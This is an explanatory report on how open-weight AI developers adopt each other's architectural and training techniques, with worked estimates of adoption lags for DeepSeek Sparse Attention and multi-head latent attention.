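# How fast architectural and training techniques spread between open AI developers

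## What do open developers publish, and what counts as adopting a technique?

An open AI developer is an organisation that releases the weights of its language models, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. Most open developers also publish a technical report, usually without peer review, that describes the model's architecture (the arrangement of its computations) and some of how it was trained. Competitors read these reports closely. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, observed that new releases reuse training methods, architecture choices and data from earlier ones. Because releases are dated, an outsider can often establish when a technique first appeared and how long a second developer took to use it. Those intervals suggest how long a developer that finds a better method can expect to be the only one using it.

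### What a release contains and what it omits

The label "open source" fits few of these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, from fully open ones, whose developers also release training code and data without restrictions on use. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its weights, its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens, the short units a model reads), a full description of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input.

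A model's configuration file describes much of its architecture in a short list of named fields, such as the number of layers and the size of each part. These fields can reveal decisions that the developer never announced. For example, earlier models from the French company Mistral used sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to tokens within a fixed distance before it. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka inferred that Mistral had dropped this method from Mistral Small 3.1, because the "sliding_window" field was empty and the model's documentation did not mention it.

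Nobody can run a model's weights without knowing its architecture, so an open developer can hardly keep the architecture secret. Developers can withhold details of the training process, because the finished model runs without them. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the long first stage of training. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average and never more than ten. Developers disclosed the size of the training data for 23 of those 27 releases, but did not give its breakdown by subject domain for any of them. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind several of the techniques discussed below, met six criteria for its V2 model and three for V4-Flash. The criteria are all-or-nothing and mostly concern data and computing power, so this decline does not mean that DeepSeek has begun to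 hide its designs.

According to *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the teams behind DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi also rarely document which architectural ideas they abandoned, or why. Developers often give little evidence even for the techniques they keep. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports and found 73 claims of a new architectural or training technique. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison, meaning a test with and without the technique at the same model size, data and token count, and 34 came with no comparison at all. Language models did the classification and no human has checked it, so the exact counts may change. Still, a competitor who reads a typical report learns that a good model used the technique, but much less often whether the technique helped.

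Some developers publish much more than the minimum. With Kimi K3, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released fast attention programs and a library for moving data between parts of the model (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). In October 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses internally to serve its models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) calls this a first for a leading laboratory, and also credits NVIDIA with releasing the vast majority of its training data. Fully open projects publish the most. They include the Swiss *Apertus 1.5* (2026), with public weights, training code and datasets, and the OLMo models of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

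### The main open developers of 2026

Most of the largest open models now come from China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and the largest Chinese models before it were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, with 1.6 trillion each, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. Z.ai (Zhipu) makes the GLM models, Xiaomi makes MiMo, and MiniMax makes its own series. Alibaba's Qwen is the most used family. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 942 million downloads of Qwen models by March 2026 against 476 million for Meta's Llama, although DeepSeek had 47% of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters.

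The American open developers include NVIDIA (Nemotron), Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss), the Allen Institute and the start-up Reflection, which released its first large model in October 2026. Mistral is the best-known open developer in Europe. Meta, long the leading American open developer, switched to a closed flagship model in April 2026. According to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026), one of Meta's stated worries was unauthorised use of Llama's architecture by other laboratories.

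A model can have more than one release date. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 before publishing the weights, as Willison (2026), a software developer who logs new models, noted at the time. The weights were out by 27 November, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

### Inside one transformer layer

Nearly all of these models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of similar layers. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 61 layers. A standard layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network.

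Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents which information is relevant to the current token, the key represents which information an earlier token contains, and the value is the content passed on from that earlier token. The model scores each earlier token j by computing q·kⱼ/√d, where q is the current token's query, kⱼ is the earlier token's key, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. It converts the scores into positive weights wⱼ that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ wⱼvⱼ. Each layer does this in parallel in many "heads", each with its own matrices.

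A model writes one token at a time, and every new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them would be wasteful, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Take an invented but realistic model with 60 layers and 64 heads of 128 numbers each. It stores about 983,000 numbers per token, or roughly 2 megabytes at two bytes per number, and a text of 100,000 tokens fills some 197 gigabytes. That is more than many single AI chips can hold, which explains why so many of the techniques that have spread between developers attack the KV cache.

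Grouped-query attention (GQA) is the standard way to shrink the cache. Several query heads share one set of keys and values, and using eight sets instead of 64 reduces the cache in the example to about 25 gigabytes. Raschka cites tests in the original GQA paper and Meta's Llama 2 paper in which the loss of quality was negligible. GQA did less well in DeepSeek's own tests, and the company developed multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed vector from which the model rebuilds keys and values.

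The feed-forward network processes each token separately and typically holds most of the model's parameters. In a mixture of experts (MoE), developers replace it with many smaller networks, called experts, and add a router that picks a few of them for each token. Each MoE layer in DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts, from which the router picks eight per token, plus one that always runs, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The model can hold the knowledge of a very large network while using the compute of a much smaller one, but the operator needs enough memory to store all the parameters.

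The attention formula by itself doesn't depend on word order, so shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change its output. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), now the usual solution, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

### Why the architecture is hard to change after training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The Allen Institute trained its small OLMoE model on about 5.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly ten days on 256 NVIDIA H100 processors. Some Qwen models were trained on 36 trillion. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a problem-solver, using example dialogues, human preferences, or tasks such as mathematics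 where a program can check the answer.

Developers normally fix the architecture before pretraining starts, because a model's weights only work with the computation they were trained in. For example, a team that wants to reduce a trained model from 64 sets of keys and values to eight can average the old matrices into the new shape. But the later layers have learned to work with the old outputs, so quality drops until further training repairs the damage. For larger changes, it may be simpler to start over. Some changes need less training, especially teaching a model to handle longer texts. Wang and colleagues propose a test procedure in which a model trains on about 150 billion tokens in sequences of 8,000 tokens, then on only 10 billion more in sequences of 64,000.

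Post-training carries no such penalty because it starts from a saved copy of the base model. A developer who learns of a better method can go back to that copy and try again. Xiaomi did this in 2026, when it built MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the same base as its predecessor, V2.5, and spent far more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Brand and Lambert reported in October that V2.6-Pro topped Artificial Analysis's ranking of open models.

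### What counts as adoption

From here on, a developer adopts a technique when it trains and releases a model using a technique that someone else published first. Three other cases look similar in the data but need to be treated separately.

Independent discovery is the hardest possibility to rule out, since two teams short of memory may well reach the same solution, and knowing which came first proves little. Explicit credit is the best available evidence of adoption. Alibaba's Qwen3 report, for example, credits a 2023 paper for QK-norm, a step that rescales queries and keys to keep training stable. Türkoğlu read the attributions in seven reports and found that each credited its sources for the parts he examined. This small sample suggests that open developers have no strong habit of hiding where their parts come from. Names are a less reliable guide than credits. Falcon's developers called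 GQA "multigroup" attention, though they gave the usual name and the source in the same sentence.

Fine-tuning someone else's weights is not adoption either. AI Singapore built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for South-East Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen, so it inherited Qwen's attention design rather than choosing one. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of the new derivatives uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2026 came from Qwen. Counting them would make each of Alibaba's choices look like thousands of adoptions.

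Finally, a citation shows only that a team knew of a technique. The team may have tried it and rejected it. For example, OLMoE tested shared experts, which are always active and which DeepSeek uses, and reported that they did not help.

### How techniques travel

Papers are the most visible route. Sliding-window attention appeared in the Longformer paper of 2020, and Google later used it in Gemma 2.

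Code libraries make published techniques easier to reuse. Hugging Face maintains a widely used library, transformers, with reference code for most open models, and Türkoğlu counted 47 architectures in it that borrow core blocks of code from Llama. This count is weak evidence that Llama influenced their design. Since about 2024, the library's maintainers have written the code for new models by editing the code for older ones, so some of the borrowing reflects the maintainers' working habits. Small code changes can also be important design changes. For example, Qwen3's attention code differs from Llama's by two added lines, two altered lines and a switch that is off by default.

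Released weights let a competitor run the design, measure its speed and build a new model from it, as Moonshot did when it based Kimi K2 on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. Researchers who change employers also bring knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories described moving between employers as normal, but it does not trace any particular technique to a particular move.

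Finally, developers can reconstruct a technique from hints. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that it had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason at length, but it did not publish the method. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own method, with comparable results. Outsiders cannot tell how much DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's hints and how much on work already under way.

### Three dates for one technique

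A technique's publication, its demonstration in a strong model, and its adoption by other developers can happen at three different times. DeepSeek described MLA in May 2024, in its report on V2. In December it released V3, which used the same attention design and outperformed other open-weight models of the time, including Meta's largest Llama 3. But according to Raschka, V3's architecture gained wide attention and adoption only after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture and different post-training. A lag measured from the V2 report therefore includes about eight months in which the design was public but few developers outside DeepSeek had much reason to trust it. A lag measured from R1 excludes those months.

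## How is an adoption lag measured?

An adoption lag runs from the day one developer publishes a technique to the day another developer releases a model that uses it. Measuring it requires a start date, an end date and a list of the developers that could have adopted the technique, and each choice can change the measured lag by months. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek introduced in September 2025, is a useful example because its adopters are few enough to list and most developers have not adopted it so far.

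### What DeepSeek Sparse Attention does

In ordinary attention, the model compares every new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DSA adds a small scoring module, the "lightning indexer", which picks the earlier tokens that the new token will attend to. According to DeepSeek's report on the finished model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the indexer scores an earlier token s for the current token t as

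I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s)),

where j runs over the indexer's heads, q and k are the indexer's own small queries and keys, w is a weight for each head, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a text of 128,000 tokens. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but it has few heads and can work with 8-bit numbers, so it costs much less than the attention it replaces.

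DSA saves computation rather than memory. The model has to keep all earlier keys and values because the indexer may pick any of them later, and it also stores the indexer's keys.

DeepSeek added DSA to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, instead of pretraining a new one. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, so that its scores imitated the existing attention. Then it switched the selection on and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens. The resulting model, V3.2-Exp, performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus in DeepSeek's tests and was much cheaper to run on long texts.

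### Choosing the start and the end

DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) in V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, and published its full report on V3.2 in December. The earliest outside model with DSA in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* is Z.ai's GLM-5, dated 11 February 2026. The lag is five calendar months from the experimental model and two from the report. September is the better start, because DeepSeek released running code with V3.2-Exp's weights and a competitor could begin work from that. In general, the lag should be measured from when outsiders first have enough detail to build the technique, whether from a paper, weights or code.

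For older techniques, even the origin can be uncertain. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) listed 26 innovations that came from companies and checked which of them the ten largest publicly documented language models used. One was pre-normalization, which rescales numbers before each part of a layer instead of after it. A survey credited one paper for it, while the developers of Megatron-LM cited two others. Cottier and his colleagues dropped weight decay, a standard way to keep a model's weights small, because it derives from older statistics and they could not settle on an origin.

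Google's 14 innovations appeared 55 times across the ten models, OpenAI's five appeared 19 times, and Meta's three appeared 13 times. Each company's innovations were used in about four of the ten models on average, so Google led because it had produced more of them. Cottier and colleagues recorded whether a model used an innovation, not how long adoption took, and they left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because too little was public about them. They asked readers to treat the counts with particular caution because the choice of innovations and models was somewhat arbitrary.

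There are three reasonable choices for the end date. First outside use is the date when another developer first releases a model of any size that contains the technique. Flagship use is the date when another developer first puts the technique in its leading model. The third is the date by which half of the developers that could have adopted the technique have done so. For DSA, the first two dates are the same because GLM-5 was Z.ai's leading model, and the third has not arrived.

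The first outside use of a technique is the easiest to find, but its date depends entirely on the fastest developer. Suppose 16 developers each have a 5% chance of adopting a technique in any given month. The first adoption will come after just under two months on average, but after 13 months about half of the developers will still not have adopted it. With more developers, the first adoption would come even sooner, even if each developer were no quicker to adopt. A short lag to first use therefore shows that someone could copy the technique quickly, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the typical developer adopts it.

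### Reading a technique from the configuration file

For most architectural techniques, the evidence of adoption is in the configuration file that comes with the weights. The table lists the fields to look for. Where model families use different names for the same field, the table uses the name in DeepSeek's files.

| Technique | Field | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | `num_key_value_heads` | Fewer key-value heads than query heads |
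| Sliding-window attention | `sliding_window` | The window's length, or nothing if the model has none |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | `kv_lora_rank` | The length of the compressed vector |
| Mixture of experts | `n_routed_experts`, `num_experts_per_tok` | Experts per layer, and how many run for each token |
| Multi-token prediction | `num_nextn_predict_layers` | The number of extra prediction layers |
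| Rotary-embedding scaling | `rope_scaling` | The method and the factor by which it stretches the context |
| DSA | `index_topk` | How many tokens the indexer selects |

Field names vary between model families. Qwen's files, for example, give the number of experts as `num_experts`, so a script that searches for only one name will miss some adopters. Fields can also mislead when read alone. DeepSeek-V3's file lists 128 query heads and 128 key-value heads, which looks like plain attention with no sharing, and only `kv_lora_rank` shows that the model uses MLA. The file and the developer's own description sometimes differ. Raschka's card for the largest Ling 3.0 model, from Ant Group's InclusionAI team, lists a context length of one million tokens as reported and 262,144 in the configuration file.

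Some architectural choices have no field in the configuration file. The library code for Qwen3 always applies QK-norm, for example, so a reader has to find it in the code or the technical report. Training methods usually leave no trace in the configuration file either. Reports are then the only evidence, and they can come late. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* described "Keep Routing", a step for reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models. The software records which experts the router picks when the model writes a practice answer, then uses the same experts when it updates the weights. DeepSeek called this crucial for stable training and said it had used the step since V3-0324, a model from March 2025, about nine months before the report.

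### What library code and technical reports add

Hugging Face's transformers library is another record of what models share. For 164 dated language-model architectures in the library, Türkoğlu examined three core blocks of code: the attention, the feed-forward network, and the layer that combines them. At least two of the three blocks came from another model in 2 of the 15 architectures added in 2023, 17 of 30 in 2024, 39 of 48 in 2025, and 38 of 43 in 2026 up to 13 November. Llama was the source of 80 of the 288 reused blocks, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 13, Qwen3-MoE with 12, and Mistral with 10.

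The library's switch to editing older code explains part of the rise, and Türkoğlu could not tell how much, so these figures do not show that developers began to copy each other more. Shared code still helps determine whether a model uses a technique, since a model that runs DeepSeek-V3's attention code computes attention in much the same way as DeepSeek-V3, whoever wrote the code. But readers cannot tell from it when the developer chose the design or where the idea came from.

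The same study also indicates how well language models can read technical reports, which matters to anyone who wants to date hundreds of adoptions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the sample's 40 reports with the same instructions. They had to support every answer with an exact quotation, and a script checked that the quotation existed. Even so, both models identified only 51 of the same claims of novelty, and another 53 appeared on just one model's list. A third model, Grok 4.7, judged those 53 and settled the disagreements.

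Grok's judgment decided 33 of the 73 claims in the final count, including seven of the 19 with a controlled comparison. For claims that both of the first two models had found, their agreement on the strength of the evidence had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One report can also shift a whole year's results. Meituan's LongCat-Flash report accounts for nine of the 27 claims from 2025, and none of those nine has a controlled comparison.

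A machine-made list of adoption dates would probably have similar gaps, which would bias the lags. If the list omits the first report that mentions a technique but includes the second, the lag comes out too long. If it omits every mention by one developer, that developer looks like a non-adopter. Reports also cover only part of the field. Of the 171 language-model architectures then in the library, 80 had no linked paper.

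### Which developers have adopted DSA

Raschka's gallery avoids some of this trouble because one person maintains it and each model has a card with its release date, attention design and mix of layers. *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* explains that the gallery grew out of diagrams Raschka had drawn for his own articles, and that most cards link to the configuration file and the technical report. Readers can report mistakes. The gallery does not include every model, so an unlisted one may have used DSA before GLM-5 did. Some cards also appear late, so any copy of the gallery is likely to undercount the latest releases. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) records that LongCat-Flash-Lite was added on 10 May 2026, although its card gives a release date of 28 January.

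Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts how many cards use each kind of attention. The September 2026 copy lists 6 DSA models among 101 cards, and the December copy lists 14 among 138. Four of the six in September were versions of Z.ai's GLM-5, and the others were DeepSeek's own V3.2 and Tencent's Hy4-preview, so only two outside developers had adopted DSA by then. The 14 models in December came from DeepSeek and seven outside developers. The number of outside adopters had more than tripled, while the number of models had little more than doubled.

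The table shows the first DSA model from six of those seven, with lags in calendar months after September 2025. Because DeepSeek's report gives only the month for V3.2-Exp, each lag may be off by up to a month.

| Developer | First model with DSA | Release date | Lag in months | Layers with DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 5 | 78 of 78 |
| Tencent | Hy4-preview | 28 August 2026 | 11 | 78 of 78 |
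| NaiveAI | Naive-N0.5-Flash | 27 September 2026 | 12 | 9 of 48 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | 13 | 72 of 72 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 14 | 24 of 93 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 5 November 2026 | 14 | 6 of 43 |

The seventh is the Russian bank Sber, whose GigaChat 4 entered the gallery after 27 November, too late for the calculations below. The remaining models in the December count are later versions from developers already in the table. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April, GLM-5.2 on 17 June, GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August and GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Tencent released the full Hy4 on 20 November, and Hy4-flash entered the gallery soon afterwards.

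The last column of the table shows differences that a yes-or-no count of adoption leaves out. Z.ai, Tencent and Mistral used DSA in every layer of these models, but Baidu used it in only six of 43 layers.

### Developers that have not adopted

The average lag of the six developers in the table is 11.5 months, but this excludes every developer that has not adopted DSA. As of late November 2026, the lags of those developers were known only to exceed 14 months. Statisticians call such observations censored. Dropping them makes adoption look faster than it is, because the average then omits the slowest developers.

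A better estimate starts from a list of the developers that could have adopted DSA. One reasonable list is every developer other than DeepSeek that released a model of its own with more than 100 billion parameters between February and August 2026. The gallery contains 16 of them. Four had adopted DSA by 27 November: Z.ai, Tencent, Mistral and Moonshot. The other 12 had not: Alibaba, Cohere, InclusionAI, MiniMax, Motif, NVIDIA, Poolside, Sarvam, StepFun, Thinking Machines, Upstage and Xiaomi.

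Developers have to be chosen for the list without regard to whether they adopted DSA. Baidu and NaiveAI are not on it because their first large models in the 2026 gallery came out after August. Adding Baidu because it adopted DSA would bias the result, since the same rule excludes Meta's Muse Spark Open, which came out in October without DSA.

The Kaplan–Meier formula, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, gives the share of developers still without the technique t months after publication:

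S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over every month tᵢ up to t in which someone adopted.

Here dᵢ is the number of developers that adopted in month tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were still under observation and had not adopted before that month. In month 5, one of the 16 developers adopted, so S(5) = 15/16, or 94%. In month 11, one of the remaining 15 adopted, so S(11) = 15/16 × 14/15, or 88%. The share without DSA falls to 81% when Mistral adopts in month 13 and to 75% when Moonshot adopts in month 14. The median lag is the time by which half of the developers have adopted, so it is longer than 14 months.

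The average lag of adopters alone gives a very different impression and depends heavily on when someone calculates it. In June 2026, Z.ai was the only adopter on the list and the average was 5 months. The average had risen to 8 months by the end of August, when Tencent had joined, and to almost 11 by late November. It rose because later adopters had had time to appear, not because DSA was spreading more slowly.

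Every developer here has the same observation period, so the formula gives the same answer as dividing 12 by 16. The formula is useful when the periods differ. For example, one could argue that a developer's choices are visible only when it releases something. On that view, Sarvam should drop out of the calculation after month 6, because its latest model in the gallery dates from March. The next table compares the two approaches.

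| Month | Adopter | Without DSA, if all are followed to November | Without DSA, if each is followed to its latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Z.ai | 94% (16 observed) | 94% (16 observed) |
| 11 | Tencent | 88% (15 observed) | 84% (10 observed) |
| 13 | Mistral | 81% (14 observed) | 70% (6 observed) |
| 14 | Moonshot | 75% (13 observed) | 35% (2 observed) |

The final figure of 35% is unreliable. Only Moonshot and Thinking Machines were still under observation in month 14, so one company's decision halved the estimate. The formula also assumes that developers who drop out would have adopted at the same rate as those who remain, and there is no particular reason to believe this of a company that has released nothing since March. Up to month 13, though, both approaches show that most developers had not adopted DSA.

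### Counting new base models instead of months

A lag measured in months doesn't account for how often a developer trains new models, and some do so much more often than others. An alternative is to count the new base models a developer released without the technique before adopting it. Z.ai used DSA in its first new base model of 2026. Tencent released Hy3-preview without DSA in April and Hy4-preview with it in August. Mistral released Mistral Small 4 without DSA in March and Mistral Large 4 with it in October. Moonshot released one new base model without it, Kimi K3 in July, before adopting DSA. The four developers' lags of 5, 11, 13 and 14 months become zero, one, one and one skipped models, which makes the later adopters look less slow.

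In the monthly count, Sarvam and Alibaba both have lags of more than 14 months, but Alibaba's is much stronger evidence of a decision against DSA. Sarvam released its only two 2026 models in the gallery on the same day in March, so it has had one real chance to adopt DSA. Alibaba has released at least two new designs since February, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and chose a kind of attention other than DSA both times.

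This measure works best for techniques that a developer has to build in before pretraining, such as MLA. DSA does not need a new base model, so a developer can adopt it with any update. Z.ai's report, *GLM-5* (2026), says the company added DSA after the main training, and that 20 billion tokens were enough for the sparse stage, compared with DeepSeek's 943.7 billion. When Z.ai gave the DSA and MLA versions the same further training, the two tied on benchmarks. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) puts GLM-5's pretraining at 28.5 trillion tokens, so the sparse stage added less than 0.1% to that total. Moonshot went further and converted a finished model. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with DSA in place of full attention in 24 layers, plus more post-training.

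### Errors in the counts and dates

The most obvious error is to count variants of a model as separate adoptions. GLM-5.1 has the same architecture as GLM-5 and differs in its post-training, so counting both would count one decision twice. The estimates above therefore use only each developer's first model with DSA.

A model built from another developer's model inherits its architecture, which can be mistaken for adoption. In September 2026, the American company Fireworks released Ember-1, which it made by further post-training Kimi K3. Ember-1 has all of K3's architectural features, so someone counting carelessly would record Fireworks as adopting each of them within two months. NaiveAI's case is less clear. It built its first DSA model from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 but replaced some of the attention layers with DSA, so it adopted DSA and inherited most of the rest.

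Categories are harder to define, because techniques change as they spread. Mistral Large 4 uses what Raschka calls a modified DSA, which reuses the indexer's selections across layers. *IndexCache* (2026) proposed this idea because running a separate indexer in every layer takes a lot of computation on long texts. Meituan's latest LongCat model also selects the top 2,048 tokens and reuses the selections, but Meituan calls its design LongCat Sparse Attention and the gallery does not class it as DSA. Sources disagree even about DeepSeek's own V4-Flash. The gallery puts it in a separate category for compressed attention, whereas *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) treats it as a DSA model because 21 of its layers use a lightning indexer.

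The number of adopters depends on how broadly the technique is defined. Three of the 12 non-adopters on the list released models with their own sparse attention: MiniMax in June, Alibaba in August and StepFun in September. Alibaba's version also uses a learned indexer. If all three count as adopters of the broader idea, 7 of the 16 developers had adopted it by late November instead of 4. That is still less than half, so the median lag stays above 14 months under either definition. But the broader count mixes copying with independent work, and the gallery does not record who influenced whom. Categories can also change between copies, so comparing two dates requires applying the same definition to both.

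Finally, release dates don't show when a developer decided to adopt a technique. Kimi K3 came out without DSA ten months after V3.2-Exp, and K3.1 Pro added it 100 days later. Moonshot may have settled K3's design before it had tested DSA, or it may have planned to add DSA afterwards. The lag is 14 months either way. The release date can also be ambiguous, because the gallery gives a single date for K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot sold before it published the weights.

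Commercial pressure also affects release dates. Recode China AI reports that nearly every leading Chinese laboratory except DeepSeek rushed out a flagship model before the Chinese New Year on 17 February 2026, partly because of rumours that DeepSeek-V4 was about to appear. GLM-5 was one of those models, so the holiday may partly explain its five-month lag, the shortest for DSA.

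## How did multi-head latent attention spread from DeepSeek to other developers?

DeepSeek's earlier attention design, multi-head latent attention (MLA), has had about two and a half years to spread, compared with little more than a year for DSA. Outside DeepSeek, MLA appeared in a small model within four months and in a flagship model after 14 months. By December 2026 at least twelve other developers had chosen it, although most open models still use grouped-query attention (GQA).

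### How MLA compresses keys and values

Instead of storing separate keys and values for every head, an MLA model stores one short vector per token in each layer and rebuilds them from it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps. If h is the token's vector, the model first computes

c = Wᴰ h,

where Wᴰ is a learned matrix called the down-projection. In V3, h has 7,168 numbers and c, the latent vector, has 512. Two more learned matrices, the up-projections, turn c into keys and values for all the heads:

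k = Wᴷ c and v = Wⱽ c.

V3 has 128 heads of 128 numbers each, so k and v have 16,384 numbers each, or 32,768 together. A vector of 512 numbers can't hold everything that 32,768 independent numbers could, but the model learns these matrices during pretraining, along with its other weights, so it learns which information to keep.

Rebuilding the keys of every earlier token at each step would take a lot of computation. The software can avoid it by rearranging the formula. For any one head, the score between a query q and a rebuilt key is

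q · (Wᴷ c) = (Wᴷᵀ q) · c,

so the software can multiply the query by the matrix once and compare the result directly with the stored latent vectors. As *LIMINAL* (2025) explains, the up-projection for the values can likewise be combined with the matrix that produces the layer's output.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) would spoil this shortcut. Its rotation of the keys would come between the query and Wᴷ, so the software would need a different combined matrix for every distance between tokens. DeepSeek therefore put the position in a separate key,

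kᴿ = RoPE(Wᴿ h),

which has 64 numbers in V3 and is the same for all heads. Each query also has a second part, qᴿ, to match it. The score for head i is then

(qᵢ · kᵢ + qᵢᴿ · kᴿ) / √(128 + 64).

Only c and kᴿ go into the KV cache.

### How much memory MLA saves

The table compares MLA with two alternatives in a model of V3's shape, with 61 layers and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers.

| Attention design | Numbers per token per layer | Bytes per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
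|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 128 heads | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 3,997,696 | 400 GB |
| GQA with 8 sets of keys and values | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 249,856 | 25 GB |
| MLA | 512 + 64 = 576 | 70,272 | 7 GB |

MLA needs about 69 KiB per token, which is 57 times less than full attention and 3.6 times less than GQA. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for V3 and compares it with two models that use GQA, Qwen2.5-72B at 328 kilobytes per token and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 516. Those gaps are wider than 3.6 times partly because both models have more layers than V3, so 3.6 is the fairer measure of the attention design.

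DeepSeek also claimed that MLA improves quality. Raschka notes that MLA did slightly better than full attention in the V2 tests that were unfavorable to GQA. DeepSeek ran these tests on its own models with its own training methods, and Z.ai later got a different result. Developers would have little reason to choose GQA for a new model if DeepSeek's result held for all of them.

### What serving software had to support first

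An MLA model saves memory only if the software that runs it can work with latent vectors. Software that rebuilt the keys and values and stored those instead would need a cache as large as in full attention. The software also has to reserve the right amount of memory for the latent vectors. If it sized the cache from the 128 key-value heads in V3's configuration file, it would reserve 57 times as much memory as needed, according to the figures in *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026).

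Running a large model on several chips creates another problem. Serving software often splits attention by heads, so that each chip stores the keys and values for its own heads. In MLA all the heads use the same latent vector, so every chip would need a full copy of the cache. SGLang, an open-source serving program, avoids this with data-parallel attention. Each chip handles the attention for different requests and stores the cache only for those, which leaves room to serve more requests at once, according to SGLang's *DeepSeek Model Optimizations*.

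Building fast software for MLA took months. LMSYS's *SGLang v0.3 Release* (2024) announced up to seven times higher throughput for MLA on 4 September 2024, four months after DeepSeek-V2. LMSYS's *SGLang v0.4* (2024) added data-parallel attention on 4 December and reported up to 1.9 times faster text generation. When DeepSeek released V3 later that month, developers who copied its attention design could use software that others had already written and improved.

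### From DeepSeek-V2 to Kimi K2

The table gives the first MLA models from several developers, plus DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Lags are in calendar months.

| Model | Developer | Date | Months after V2 | Months after V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | OpenBMB | 5 September 2024 | 4 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 7 | 0 |
| Moonlight | Moonshot | February 2025 | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 14 | 7 |
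| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | By February 2026 | 21 at most | 14 at most |
| Ling 2.5 | InclusionAI | 16 February 2026 | 21 | 14 |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | 6 March 2026 | 22 | 15 |
| Hy4-preview | Tencent | 28 August 2026 | 27 | 20 |

MiniCPM3, from the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB, appears to be the first model from outside DeepSeek to use MLA. It has 4 billion parameters and is meant to run on devices such as phones, where memory is scarce. According to Hugging Face's *MiniCPM3*, OpenBMB took MLA from DeepSeek-V2 but used an ordinary feed-forward network instead of a mixture of experts. Its latent vector is also smaller than DeepSeek-V2's, with 256 numbers.

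Dates from library code can be very misleading, as MiniCPM3 also shows. Hugging Face added the model to its transformers library on 22 June 2026, 21 months after its release. Until then, users ran it with code that OpenBMB supplied alongside the weights. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM3-4B* repository already had an example for vLLM, another serving program, on 5 September 2024.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 was the first flagship from another developer in this list to use MLA. It came out 14 months after V2 made MLA public and seven months after V3. The seven-month lag is the better estimate of how quickly a competitor can reproduce a proven architecture, because Moonshot copied V3's particular design and could examine it at full size, with weights, only once V3 was released.

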